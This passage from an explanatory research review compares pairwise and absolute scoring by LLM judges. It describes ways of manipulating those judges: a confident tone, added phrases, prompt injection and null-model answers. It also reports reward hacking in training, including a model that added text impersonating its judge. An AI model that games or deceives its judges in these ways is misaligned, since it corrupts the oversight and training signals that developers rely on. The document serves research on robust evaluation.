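If the evaluator averages the probabilities from both orders and picks the outcome with the highest average, the assertive answer wins, even though the judge's choice depended almost entirely on order. Tripathi and colleagues say they combined the results from both orders, but they don't say exactly how. Some of the difference in tie rates may therefore come from measuring comparisons at a finer resolution than scores.

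The restyling was also sometimes relevant to the formatting rules. In a published example about Arctic weather, one rule requires more than five capitalised words. The plain answer has 9 and the assertive version has 22. Both comply, but a judge asked which one follows the rules better might reasonably choose the assertive version. The wordy and flattering versions keep the original 9, so this problem doesn't affect every style.

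### Worse answers in a confident tone

The most telling test used pairs with a correct winner. GPT-4 wrote further answers that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, then made assertive versions of them. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judged each of these against a plain answer that obeyed every rule. Without the assertive tone, the judges generally identified the better answer under both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring, most reliably when the worse answer broke several rules. The assertive tone hardly changed the accuracy of absolute scores but sharply reduced that of pairwise comparisons, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two rules.

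This test compares the effect of style with the effect of quality within each format, because scores and win probabilities have no common unit. A confident tone outweighed a broken rule in many pairwise comparisons but rarely in absolute scoring. The absolute scores also reflected the broken rule, so a scale too coarse to separate any of the answers can't explain their stability.

Tripathi and colleagues then tested whether a change of tone could move a chatbot up a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo rating, a chess system that estimates strength from wins and losses. For absolute scoring, they first turned each pair of scores into a win or a loss. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated the ratings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the restyled chatbots rose considerably under pairwise comparison and less under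 absolute scoring.

The leaderboard result is weaker evidence than the test with broken rules, because the three chatbots differed between the two formats. They were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B under pairwise comparison, but the paper lists GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 under absolute scoring. GPT-4 was easily the most capable of the six, so if that list is right, the absolute scores were robust to restyling but ranked the chatbots badly even before it.

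It is uncertain how far these findings extend to other judges. Tripathi and colleagues did not use GPT models as judges, partly because GPT models had written or rewritten many of the answers. Those models also had a strong position bias, which the researchers could not correct without token probabilities. The tests with a checkable answer covered only one criterion, whether responses followed formatting rules. The researchers also left open whether reasoning before the verdict would help.

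### Why close pairs are exposed

When two answers are close in quality, a slight preference for one style is enough to decide the comparison. The logistic model from the first section makes this concrete. Suppose a judge's preference for confident prose is worth 0.5 in log-odds, and compare a plain explanation of cold mountaintops with a more confident one:

| Quality lead of the plain answer | Plain answer's win probability if styles match | With a confident rival | Likelier winner with a confident rival |
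|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | Confident answer |
| 0.3 | 57% | 45% | Confident answer |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | Plain answer |
| 3 | 95% | 92% | Plain answer |

In the first row, the judge favors the confident answer by only 62% to 38%. But if the evaluator records only the more likely winner, the confident answer wins every such pair. A judge that rarely declares a tie therefore turns a slight preference into many wins.

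*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows that LLM judges can be inconsistent on close pairs even without manipulation. The study used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen so that both were good. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively. Both judges still named winners in the pairwise comparisons, but 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts, respectively, disagreed with their own majority verdict for the same question. On the 15 least stable questions, the average was 23.6%.

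The study concludes that comparison amplifies differences in quality that don't exist. Its data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The main statistical test compared the models' scores across all the questions, so clear wins on individual questions could cancel out if they favored different models. On the other 14 questions, only 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, so the judges may have found a real difference, or consistently preferred one style, even though the scores barely differed. The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so position bias contributed to the instability. Single scores were no steadier, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap.

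The rule that turns verdicts into winners can also matter. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the judge while keeping fixed the answers from two models with nearly equal win rates. If a judge declared a tie with the answers in one order and slightly preferred one answer in the other order, the rule counted a win for that answer. Counting those cases as ties lowered the rate of changed verdicts only to 19.3%, so many changes had some other cause.

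The closeness of two answers in quality doesn't by itself explain why pairwise comparison would be easier to manipulate than absolute scoring. If a confident tone adds 0.2 points to an answer's score, it also overturns any lead smaller than 0.2 under absolute scoring. Frequent ties can hide that effect. But if scores are fine enough to avoid ties and comparison is still easier to manipulate, seeing the answers together must make the judge give style more weight.

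### What a side-by-side view may add

Research on human judgement offers an analogy. Christopher Hsee's 1996 evaluability hypothesis holds that some features are hard to judge in isolation, because people don't know what counts as a good value, and that people give these features more weight when they see the options together. In his best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but those who saw both offered more for the larger one.

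Tone, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionary example, may be easier to judge by comparison. A judge reading one answer has little basis for deciding whether it is unusually confident, but can easily see the contrast with a plainer answer. Comparison can also help, as it does with the dictionaries, because the number of entries matters more to most users than the cover. Whether comparison improves or worsens a judgement would then depend on which features differ between the options. Hsee studied people, so his results can suggest ideas about language models but are not evidence of how they work.

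Some direct evidence indicates that a model's verdict on two answers can depend on what else it sees. In a separate test of Llama-3 judges, Tripathi and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C in 7.6% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter model did so in 10.8%. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing the third answer reversed the order of the other two in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases. Fixed hidden scores would not produce these patterns without noise. The test doesn't show how much of the inconsistency is noise, or whether style causes the rest.

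### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

*The Comparative Trap* reported in 2024 that the better format depends on the test set. It measured how often judges agreed with human labels on the misleading LLMBar-Adversarial pairs described earlier, and on MT-Bench and RewardBench-Chat, which contain more ordinary chatbot answers. The table gives this agreement as accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, absolute | Misleading pairs, pairwise | MT-Bench, absolute | MT-Bench, pairwise | RewardBench-Chat, absolute | RewardBench-Chat, pairwise |
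|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.5 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.5 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

All four judges did better with absolute scoring on the misleading pairs and with pairwise comparison on the ordinary ones. Ties may have hurt absolute scoring on MT-Bench, where the study used the whole-number scores the judges printed. They can't explain the results on the other two collections, where the study used expected scores, which are fine enough to separate almost any two answers. The worse results for comparison on the misleading pairs support the idea that seeing two answers together adds weight to superficial features.

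GPT-3.5's pairwise comparisons were right only 36.1% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the superficially appealing answer usually won. Its absolute scores were right 52.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Absolute scoring therefore didn't enable GPT-3.5 to spot the misleading answers, but it kept them from winning consistently. For GPT-4o, the gap between formats was less than two percentage points.

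The figures for a fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the main results, its accuracy on misleading pairs was 61.4% for absolute scoring and 48.6% for comparison, but another table gives 61.4% for comparison, which would remove the gap. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, followed the general pattern, with 48.9% for absolute scoring and 39.2% for comparison.

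The judges often identified the flaw and chose the flawed answer anyway. Two of the researchers read 100 explanations that a judge had written before giving a wrong pairwise verdict, and 64 of them correctly described a weakness of the worse answer. That figure may overstate how well the judge understood the problem, because a judge told to list strengths and weaknesses for both answers will name some real flaws regardless. Still, it suggests that many errors arose when the judge weighed the two answers, after it had already identified a weakness in the worse one.

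### Analysing each answer before comparing

The remedy proposed in *The Comparative Trap*, called PREPAIR, separates the analysis from the comparison:

1. The judge reads the first answer alone and writes an assessment of it.
2. In a separate prompt, it does the same for the second answer.
3. It then receives both answers and both assessments and picks the better answer.

The researchers also had the judge write the same kind of assessment for each answer while seeing both answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the misleading pairs.

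| Judge | Plain comparison | Assessments with both answers in view | Separate assessments (PREPAIR) | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 |

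Separate assessments raised average accuracy by about 11 percentage points. (The paper's headline gain of 24.48% is an average of relative improvements.) Assessments written with both answers in view raised it by only about three points. Without the doubtful Llama figures, the gains were nine points for separate assessments and about one for those written with both answers in view. Most of the benefit therefore came from hiding the other answer during the analysis. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning in an ordinary comparison didn't help on average.

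For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, however, absolute scoring was slightly more accurate than PREPAIR on these pairs. On the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by about three points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 and left the other two judges' accuracy almost unchanged. It also needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, although an evaluator can reuse an assessment when the same answer appears in another comparison.

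The researchers didn't test PREPAIR against added phrases. In its first two steps, the judge reads each answer without seeing the other, the same condition in which added phrases worked so well in 2024. An inflated assessment could carry over into the final comparison, so PREPAIR's defence against misleading style might make the judge somewhat more vulnerable to added phrases.

### Other ways to win a comparison

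Pairwise comparison can also be manipulated in ways that have little to do with tone. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions inserted into documents. One type reversed 90% to 100% of pairwise choices across eight models, while another reversed 3% to 100%. The paper did not test absolute scoring. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports high win rates for "null models", which give the same uninformative answer to every question.

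Style edits that adapt to the judge's responses work in both formats. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) used them to reverse the verdict in 65% to 79% of comparisons and to raise the score by at least one point, on a scale of 1 to 9, in about 94% to 96% of single gradings. As with RobustJudge, the success rates for the two formats aren't comparable, but they show that style edits can also manipulate absolute scores. The 2025 rewrites that moved so few absolute scores were made once, without feedback from the judge.

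### How the opposite results may fit together

The type of manipulation and the closeness of the answers can explain most of these findings, but this is an inference from separate experiments. Raina and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues used different judges, and nobody appears to have tested both their phrases and style changes on the same pairs.

A short string of odd words can exploit a quirk in how a model assigns scores without making the model prefer that answer to an ordinary one. This seems to have happened with the word shared by both formats in the 2024 experiment. A confident tone, by contrast, reads as normal prose and resembles a sign of quality. A judge may find it hard to weigh in a single answer, but it stands out beside a plainer answer and can lead the judge to choose the confident one.

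How close two answers are in quality matters only if a manipulation has some influence on the verdict. Many of the summaries in the 2024 experiment were close in quality, but the phrases barely affected comparisons, so few results changed. Tone had enough influence to decide comparisons between equal answers and to outweigh one or two broken rules, though it should matter much less when one answer is plainly better. On ordinary pairs, where style doesn't favor the worse answer, the same sensitivity to differences can make comparison the more accurate format.

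FlanT5-xl, the model whose pairwise comparisons resisted short phrases in 2024, was also unusually resistant to the inserted instructions that Yin and colleagues tested. The instructions reversed at most 4.4% of its pairwise choices, while one type reversed over 99% for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model with a different architecture. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading the whole input in both directions before producing any output may protect FlanT5. Most current LLM judges don't read input this way, so pairwise comparison's advantage against short phrases could be smaller for them.

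## What happens when a model is trained against each format

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a language model learned to exploit its judge faster when the reward came from pairwise comparisons than from verdicts on single answers. Studies of image and video generation have reported the reverse. The tasks and judges differed greatly across these studies, and the step that turns verdicts into a training signal removes some of the differences between the formats.

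### How training finds a judge's errors

An attacker can try any phrase on a judge, but training can only reinforce what appears in the model's own responses. When the judge overrates a habit in those responses, training makes the habit more common, so the judge rewards it more often at the next training step.

This process can find an error only if the model's responses already trigger it now and then. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as a product:

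exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it

Their runs used 256 responses per step. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a pattern that the judge always accepts. Its exposure is 0.026 rewards per step, or about one reward every 39 steps. If a pattern appears in one response in 20 and the judge wrongly accepts it 30% of the time, it earns almost four rewards per step.

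To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues taught a small model to produce 14 patterns of empty or meaningless answer at different rates, then trained it on mathematics problems against judges that accepted or rejected one answer at a time. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That was also the pattern the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs. Before this teaching, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 patterns, and control runs without the teaching showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

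The adversarial phrases from the 2024 experiment would very rarely come up in ordinary training, because models seldom end a summary with a string of odd words. A confident tone is common, so a judge that prefers it would reward it from the first step. A model in training is therefore more likely to find the kind of weakness that Tripathi and colleagues measured, which was greater in pairwise comparison. This is an inference, since Lyu and colleagues didn't test comparisons.

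### Training on mathematics problems

The Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The researchers used the problems' known answers only to measure accuracy, not to set the reward, so they could see when the two diverged.

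In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. It did this eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Each verdict is an absolute score with only two levels.

The model soon exploited the baseline judge. Reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the true answers. The model began adding commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

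Kenton and colleagues thought comparison might be harder to exploit, because a judge might be less likely to accept a wrong solution when it also sees a correct one. They showed the judge two of the model's solutions and asked which was better. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model exploited this judge faster than it exploited the baseline. They concluded that comparison trained the model more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but that those preferences depended on factors other than correctness.

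This preliminary run used the full dataset, with no problems held out, and Kenton and colleagues compared it only with a baseline run on the same data. They used seven votes instead of eight to match the total number of judgments, so the faster exploitation doesn't come from a larger number of judgments. They published the result as curves, without numbers for the size of the difference, and did not analyse what the model had learned to write. They also did not say whether the judge saw each pair in both orders.

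The judge's task also differed between the two runs. The baseline judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, while the pairwise judge had to pick the better solution, which leaves more room for style to influence the choice. Telling the pairwise judge to consider only which final answer was correct might have given a different result.

The forced choice may explain some of the speed. If each of two solutions to a problem has a 70% chance of being correct, both are correct in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so in 58% of pairs the judge has to choose based on something other than the answer's correctness. The real share would be higher, because two solutions to an easy problem are usually both correct and two solutions to a hard problem are usually both wrong. A judge that assesses each solution alone can give both the same reward.

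A second text did help when it was a critique instead of a rival solution. In the main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the model to solve problems and to criticise the solutions, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it won almost every time by writing at length. A rival solution doesn't point out the other solution's flaws, so a judge comparing two solutions has to find them unaided.

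### Image and video studies that favour comparisons

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that pairwise rewards reduced reward hacking in a text-to-image model. Their judges were visual reward models trained to rate or compare images, rather than general language models following a judging prompt.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded the image model with absolute scores from one of these judges, its images gradually became unnaturally dark. With another judge, the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. The scores kept rising in both cases. For the pairwise version, they generated eight images per prompt, had a reward model compare them in pairs, and used each image's win rate (the share of its comparisons that it won) as its reward. These images showed neither defect. But the pairwise version also used a different reward model, so the improvement could have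 come from the judge instead of the format. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control that converted the original judge's scores to win rates by counting each image as the winner against every image with a lower score. The table shows the results on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, and an older one, GenEval, which both test how well images match their prompts.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
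|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Absolute scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise reward model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting the scores greatly reduced the drift towards darkness in the published sample images, but on UniGenBench the conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points between absolute scores and pairwise rewards. The rest of the gain came with the new reward model and could reflect a better judge, the side-by-side view, or both.

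Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random during training, which lowered the UniGenBench result only to 67.92. Averaging removes random errors but not a judge's consistent preference for some irrelevant feature, so this test provides little evidence about how such a preference would affect training with pairwise rewards. Position bias may also have affected the verdicts, since the timing tests used 28 judge calls for each group of eight images, enough to show each pair in only one order.

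The two formats had more in common in *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a video model to render rare driving scenes, such as a car spinning in place. Its pairwise and pointwise reward models were built on the same image-recognition network. On test pairs of vehicle images, the pairwise model picked the better image 95% of the time and the pointwise model 91%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the video model for 200 steps on five scenarios with each reward. They report that vehicles looked better with the pairwise reward, while the pointwise reward brought limited improvement and sometimes visible artefacts. Their evidence is a set of sample images, with no measurements. The pairwise version also discarded doubtful verdicts, counting a vehicle as a winner only if the reward model gave it a probability above 0.85. The pointwise version had no such filter, which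 could have helped regardless of the format.

The type of task may explain why these results differ from those of the mathematics experiment. Two generated images nearly always differ somewhat in quality, and researchers had trained the visual judges to detect such differences. Solutions to a mathematics problem often reach the same answer, so a pairwise judge has to choose between them based on presentation. No study appears to have tested this explanation by training one model on both kinds of task.

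### How normalisation magnifies small differences

Wang and colleagues attribute the reward hacking under absolute scores to a step called group-relative normalisation. It belongs to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and the algorithm rates each response against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

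Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When a judge gives several responses nearly equal scores, the standard deviation of those scores is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large advantage.

Suppose seven of eight responses score 4.0 and one scores 4.1. The mean is 4.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the higher-scoring response has an advantage of 0.0875 / 0.033, or about 2.65 (2.47 in software that uses the sample standard deviation). If it had scored 5.0 instead, its lead over the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large, so its advantage would be the same. An exploit that adds a tenth of a point therefore gets the same reinforcement here as one that adds a full point.

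Wang and colleagues argue that win rates solve this problem because they are more spread out than scores. But GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so a wider spread makes no difference by itself. The table shows several groups of eight responses.

| Rewards in the group | Highest advantage | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One score of 4.1, seven of 4.0 | 2.65 | −0.38 each |
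| One score of 5.0, seven of 4.0 | 2.65 | −0.38 each |
| One win rate of 0.55, seven of about 0.493 | 2.65 | −0.38 each |
| Win rates from a complete ranking (7/7, 6/7, … 0/7) | 1.53 | from 1.09 down to −1.53 |

In the third row, the judge only slightly favours one response, but normalisation amplifies that preference as much as it amplifies a small lead in score. A pairwise format alone therefore doesn't remove the problem.

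A complete ranking does change the advantages, because it spaces the responses evenly, so the top response's advantage can't exceed 1.53 however far ahead it is. This limit may explain why converting scores to win rates reduced the drift towards darkness, since image scores with many decimal places rarely tie and so produce a nearly complete ranking. But when the other seven responses are equally good, the judge still has to rank them, and training then reinforces whatever differences decided the order. Those differences add noise if they are random, but if they follow a consistent preference for some style, the model can learn to exploit that preference too.

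Lyu and colleagues found signs that the size of the advantage matters in practice. In their runs, the model exploited judges only on hard problems, where most honest answers fail and an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group. An accepted exploit on these problems received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy ones. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

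### When every response carries the exploit

As an exploit spreads, each response that contains it gains less from it. The next table assumes that the eight responses are otherwise equal and that the judge always favours the exploit by the same amount, so the figures apply to both scores and win rates.

| Responses with the exploit | Advantage of each | Advantage of each response without it |
|---|---|---|
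| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

When seven of the eight responses contain the exploit, training pushes hardest on the one honest response, making that kind of response less likely. Once all eight contain the exploit, their rewards are equal and none has an advantage. Training then doesn't push the model back toward honest responses, because no group contains one for the judge to prefer.

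Absolute scoring reinforces an exploit for longer than pairwise comparison does if training doesn't normalise rewards within the group. Suppose honest responses score 4.0, exploiting ones score 5.0, and the algorithm subtracts a fixed baseline of 4.0. When all eight responses in a group use the exploit, each still gets a reward of +1, so training continues to reinforce them. Under pairwise comparison, their win rates against one another average 0.5, so subtracting a baseline of 0.5 leaves an average reward of zero.

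A second exploit can still replace the first. Lyu and colleagues ran four tests in which the model first exploited the more common of two taught patterns, although the judge accepted the other more readily. By step 300, the other pattern had taken over in three of the four. Once most responses contain one exploit, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more readily and the model still produces it occasionally. The same should apply to pairwise rewards, where a new exploit would have to beat the old one in direct comparison.

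### When learning from differences helps

Some developers train a separate reward model on a judge's verdicts and use it to supply the rewards. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when such a model learns better from differences between scores than from the scores themselves. The analysis assumes that each score includes an offset that depends only on the prompt, like the shared offset in the additive model.

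A small example shows how the offset can mislead a reward model. Suppose each extra page of explanation really adds 0.2 points, but hard questions attract longer answers and lower scores:

| Question | Length in pages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 4.2 |
| Easy | 2 | 4.4 |
| Hard | 3 | 2.6 |
| Hard | 4 | 2.8 |

A straight line fitted to the four scores falls by 0.6 points per page, so the reward model would learn to penalize length. The score difference between the two answers to each question is +0.2, which is the right value.

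Differences also have a drawback, because each one contains the noise of two scores. When the answers to a question are very similar, the real difference between them is small compared with that noise. Lee and colleagues prove that neither approach is always better for linear reward models, such as the straight line in this example. Differences remove the error caused by the offset but can make the estimates less precise, so learning from the scores directly can work better when the offset causes little error.

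Under this theory, pairwise comparison has less of an advantage in GRPO than it might seem to, because subtracting the group mean already removes the offset from absolute scores. In the example, the scores become −0.1 and +0.1 for both the easy and the hard answers. Taking differences also doesn't cancel the effect of an exploit that only some responses contain, so a reward model trained on those differences would learn to overrate the exploit too.

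### Whether a better judge matters more than the format

Some of the variation in reward hacking comes from the judge's ability. When Kenton and colleagues switched off their judge's reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, the model exploited the judge faster. Wang (2026) compared judges more systematically in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small models on school mathematics problems. Each judge received one solution at a time and marked its final answer as correct or incorrect.

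The next table gives results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and started at 33% accuracy. Initial judge skill is the probability, measured before training, that the judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Initial judge skill | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
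| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

The best judge was fooled less, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still tripled. Many of these were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, more skilled judges tended to be fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69). Skill doesn't explain everything, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B started out almost equal but ended ten percentage points apart. With so few combinations, Wang could not separate the effect of a judge's skill from that of its lead over the model being trained.

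Accuracy on ordinary answers can also be a poor guide to how well a judge handles the odd answers that a model finds when trained against it. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge that was 97.9% accurate and the model its developers had built it from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted each of two kinds of meaningless answer on over 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%.

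None of these studies trained a model against both formats with judges of different strengths, so they can't show whether the judge's ability or the format matters more. Kenton and colleagues' result shows that the format can make a difference when the judge stays the same, but a stronger judge might have chosen the correct solution more often and reversed the outcome.

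## Choosing and testing a judging format for AI feedback

The effect of a manipulation depends partly on how the pipeline uses the judge's verdict. Raising a response's score by half a point changes a preference label only if the response overtakes the one it is compared with, whereas a filter accepts the response once its score crosses the cut-off.

### Labelling preference pairs

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used comparisons in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a model two responses and a written principle, such as a request for the less harmful response, and the model chose between them. They trained a preference model on these choices and used it to reward the chatbot in training. These labels have the weaknesses of comparison, and if the judging model consistently prefers one style, the preference model learns that preference and the chatbot then learns it too.

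For UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 scored several models' responses to each prompt. Developers turn these scores into pairs by marking a higher-scoring response as preferred. Because the scores show the size of each gap, a developer can drop the close pairs, whose order is easiest to manipulate. This doesn't work against a phrase that adds a full point to a response's score, because the phrase makes a close pair look like a clear one.

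Scores on separate criteria can also keep more detail than a preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can derive a preference from these scores but can't tell from a preference which criteria a response met. If a wordy answer wins a comparison, the label alone doesn't show whether the judge chose it for its accuracy or its wordiness.

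*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers at first used better models to write the responses in an older preference dataset, and saw no benefit. GPT-judged pairs did much better once the developers chose pairs with a large difference between the preferred and rejected responses. A large difference should also make it harder for style to reverse a label, although the developers did not test that. Their unfiltered preference data still had a length bias.

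### Filtering by a cut-off

Suppose a developer keeps only summaries that score at least 4.5 out of 5. In the 2024 experiment by Raina and colleagues, adding the four-word phrase raised the average overall quality score given by FlanT5-xl from 3.73 to 4.74. Individual summaries vary around those averages, but a filter with this judge and cut-off would have admitted many summaries because of the phrase alone.

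Pairwise comparison has no cut-off score to reach, but it also can't reject both responses when both are bad. If a judge compares two wrong explanations for why mountaintops are cold, such as wind and distance from the sun, it can only pick a winner or call a tie. A pipeline that keeps winners may then keep a wrong answer. Win rates don't solve this problem because, as Gondara and colleagues note, the winner of a weak group can have as high a win rate as the winner of a strong one.

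Cut-offs can fail without manipulation. Some judges tested by Girrbach and colleagues scored so generously that a cut-off of 7 out of 10 would probably admit many responses that GPT-4 had rejected. A new version of the judge can also suddenly change the pass rate. An anchor set would reveal this change.

Some developers keep a fixed share of the data instead. Gondara and colleagues kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt, then the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. If the judge raises every score equally, the selection doesn't change, but a response whose own score is inflated still moves up the ranking.

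The judging format had a large effect on which responses were kept. When 10% of the prompts were selected, an average of only 2% of the responses kept under either of two formats were kept under both. At 50%, the average was 15%. Random selection would give overlaps of about 1% and 7%, so the formats agreed only about twice as often as chance. However, fine-tuning on the selected data revealed no reliable ranking of the formats.

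A comparison can work as a filter if each response is compared with an answer that people have already accepted as good enough. Gondara and colleagues tested a related format, in which the judge compared every response with one fairly good response to the same prompt. DeepSeek's top choice matched GPT-4's for 52.6% of prompts in this format, compared with 60.7% when it scored responses from 0 to 100. The fixed response always appeared second, so position bias may explain part of the difference. In the RobustJudge tests, manipulated answers avoided losing to a good reference about half the time. A fixed reference is therefore safer as an additional check than as a replacement for the score.

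### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, a model writes several responses to one prompt and the judge picks one. Eddie Landesberg tested how well judges do this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a study from March 2026. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (average quality of judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of best responses − average quality of random picks)

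If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74. A judge that picks the best response recovers 100% of the possible gain over a random pick. A judge that scores all four equally recovers nothing on average, because the pipeline has to choose at random. Picking the second-best response gives −27%, because 0.70 is below the random average.

GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but it recovered only 21.0% of the possible improvement. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

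The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. GPT-5 and the reference often both scored all the responses to one prompt lower than those to another, which doesn't help choose among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

Ties made the choice even harder, because at least two responses shared the top score for 99% of prompts. Landesberg did not test manipulation, but with ties this common, even slightly inflating a response's score would help it get selected. If four responses share the top score and one is picked at random, raising one response's score by a single step increases its chance of selection from 25% to 100%.

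Landesberg then tested whether comparisons would recover more of the improvement, with conflicting results:

| Test | Judge | Recovery with scores | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some comparisons missing, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, every pair compared, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
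| Best of four, every pair compared, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the first test, GPT-5 could often tell apart responses it had scored equally. It gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which the reference preferred one response. When it compared the two responses directly, it agreed with the reference on 78.5% of these pairs. Agreement was 66.3% where the quality gap was small and 94.1% where it was large.

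The last two tests favour scores, but they are small. They used six comparisons for four responses, enough to show each pair in only one order, so position bias may have affected the results. GPT-5's scores also recovered 79.8% in the last test but only about 21% in the first two. Something besides the format must have changed between those tests, and the study doesn't explain what.

Both formats may do worse when all the responses come from one model, as they usually do in practice. In a pilot with four responses from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts, scores from GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 2.2%. The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the format. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery with scores ranged from 18.6% when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge to 69.4% when GPT-5.2 was.

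### Rewarding a model in training

Harrison Lee and colleagues tested direct scoring in their 2023 paper *RLAIF*. The reward for each response was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This takes only one judge call per response, but anything that inflates the judge's score inflates the reward. Because the average can change by small amounts, training can also reinforce an inflation too small to change the score the judge would output.

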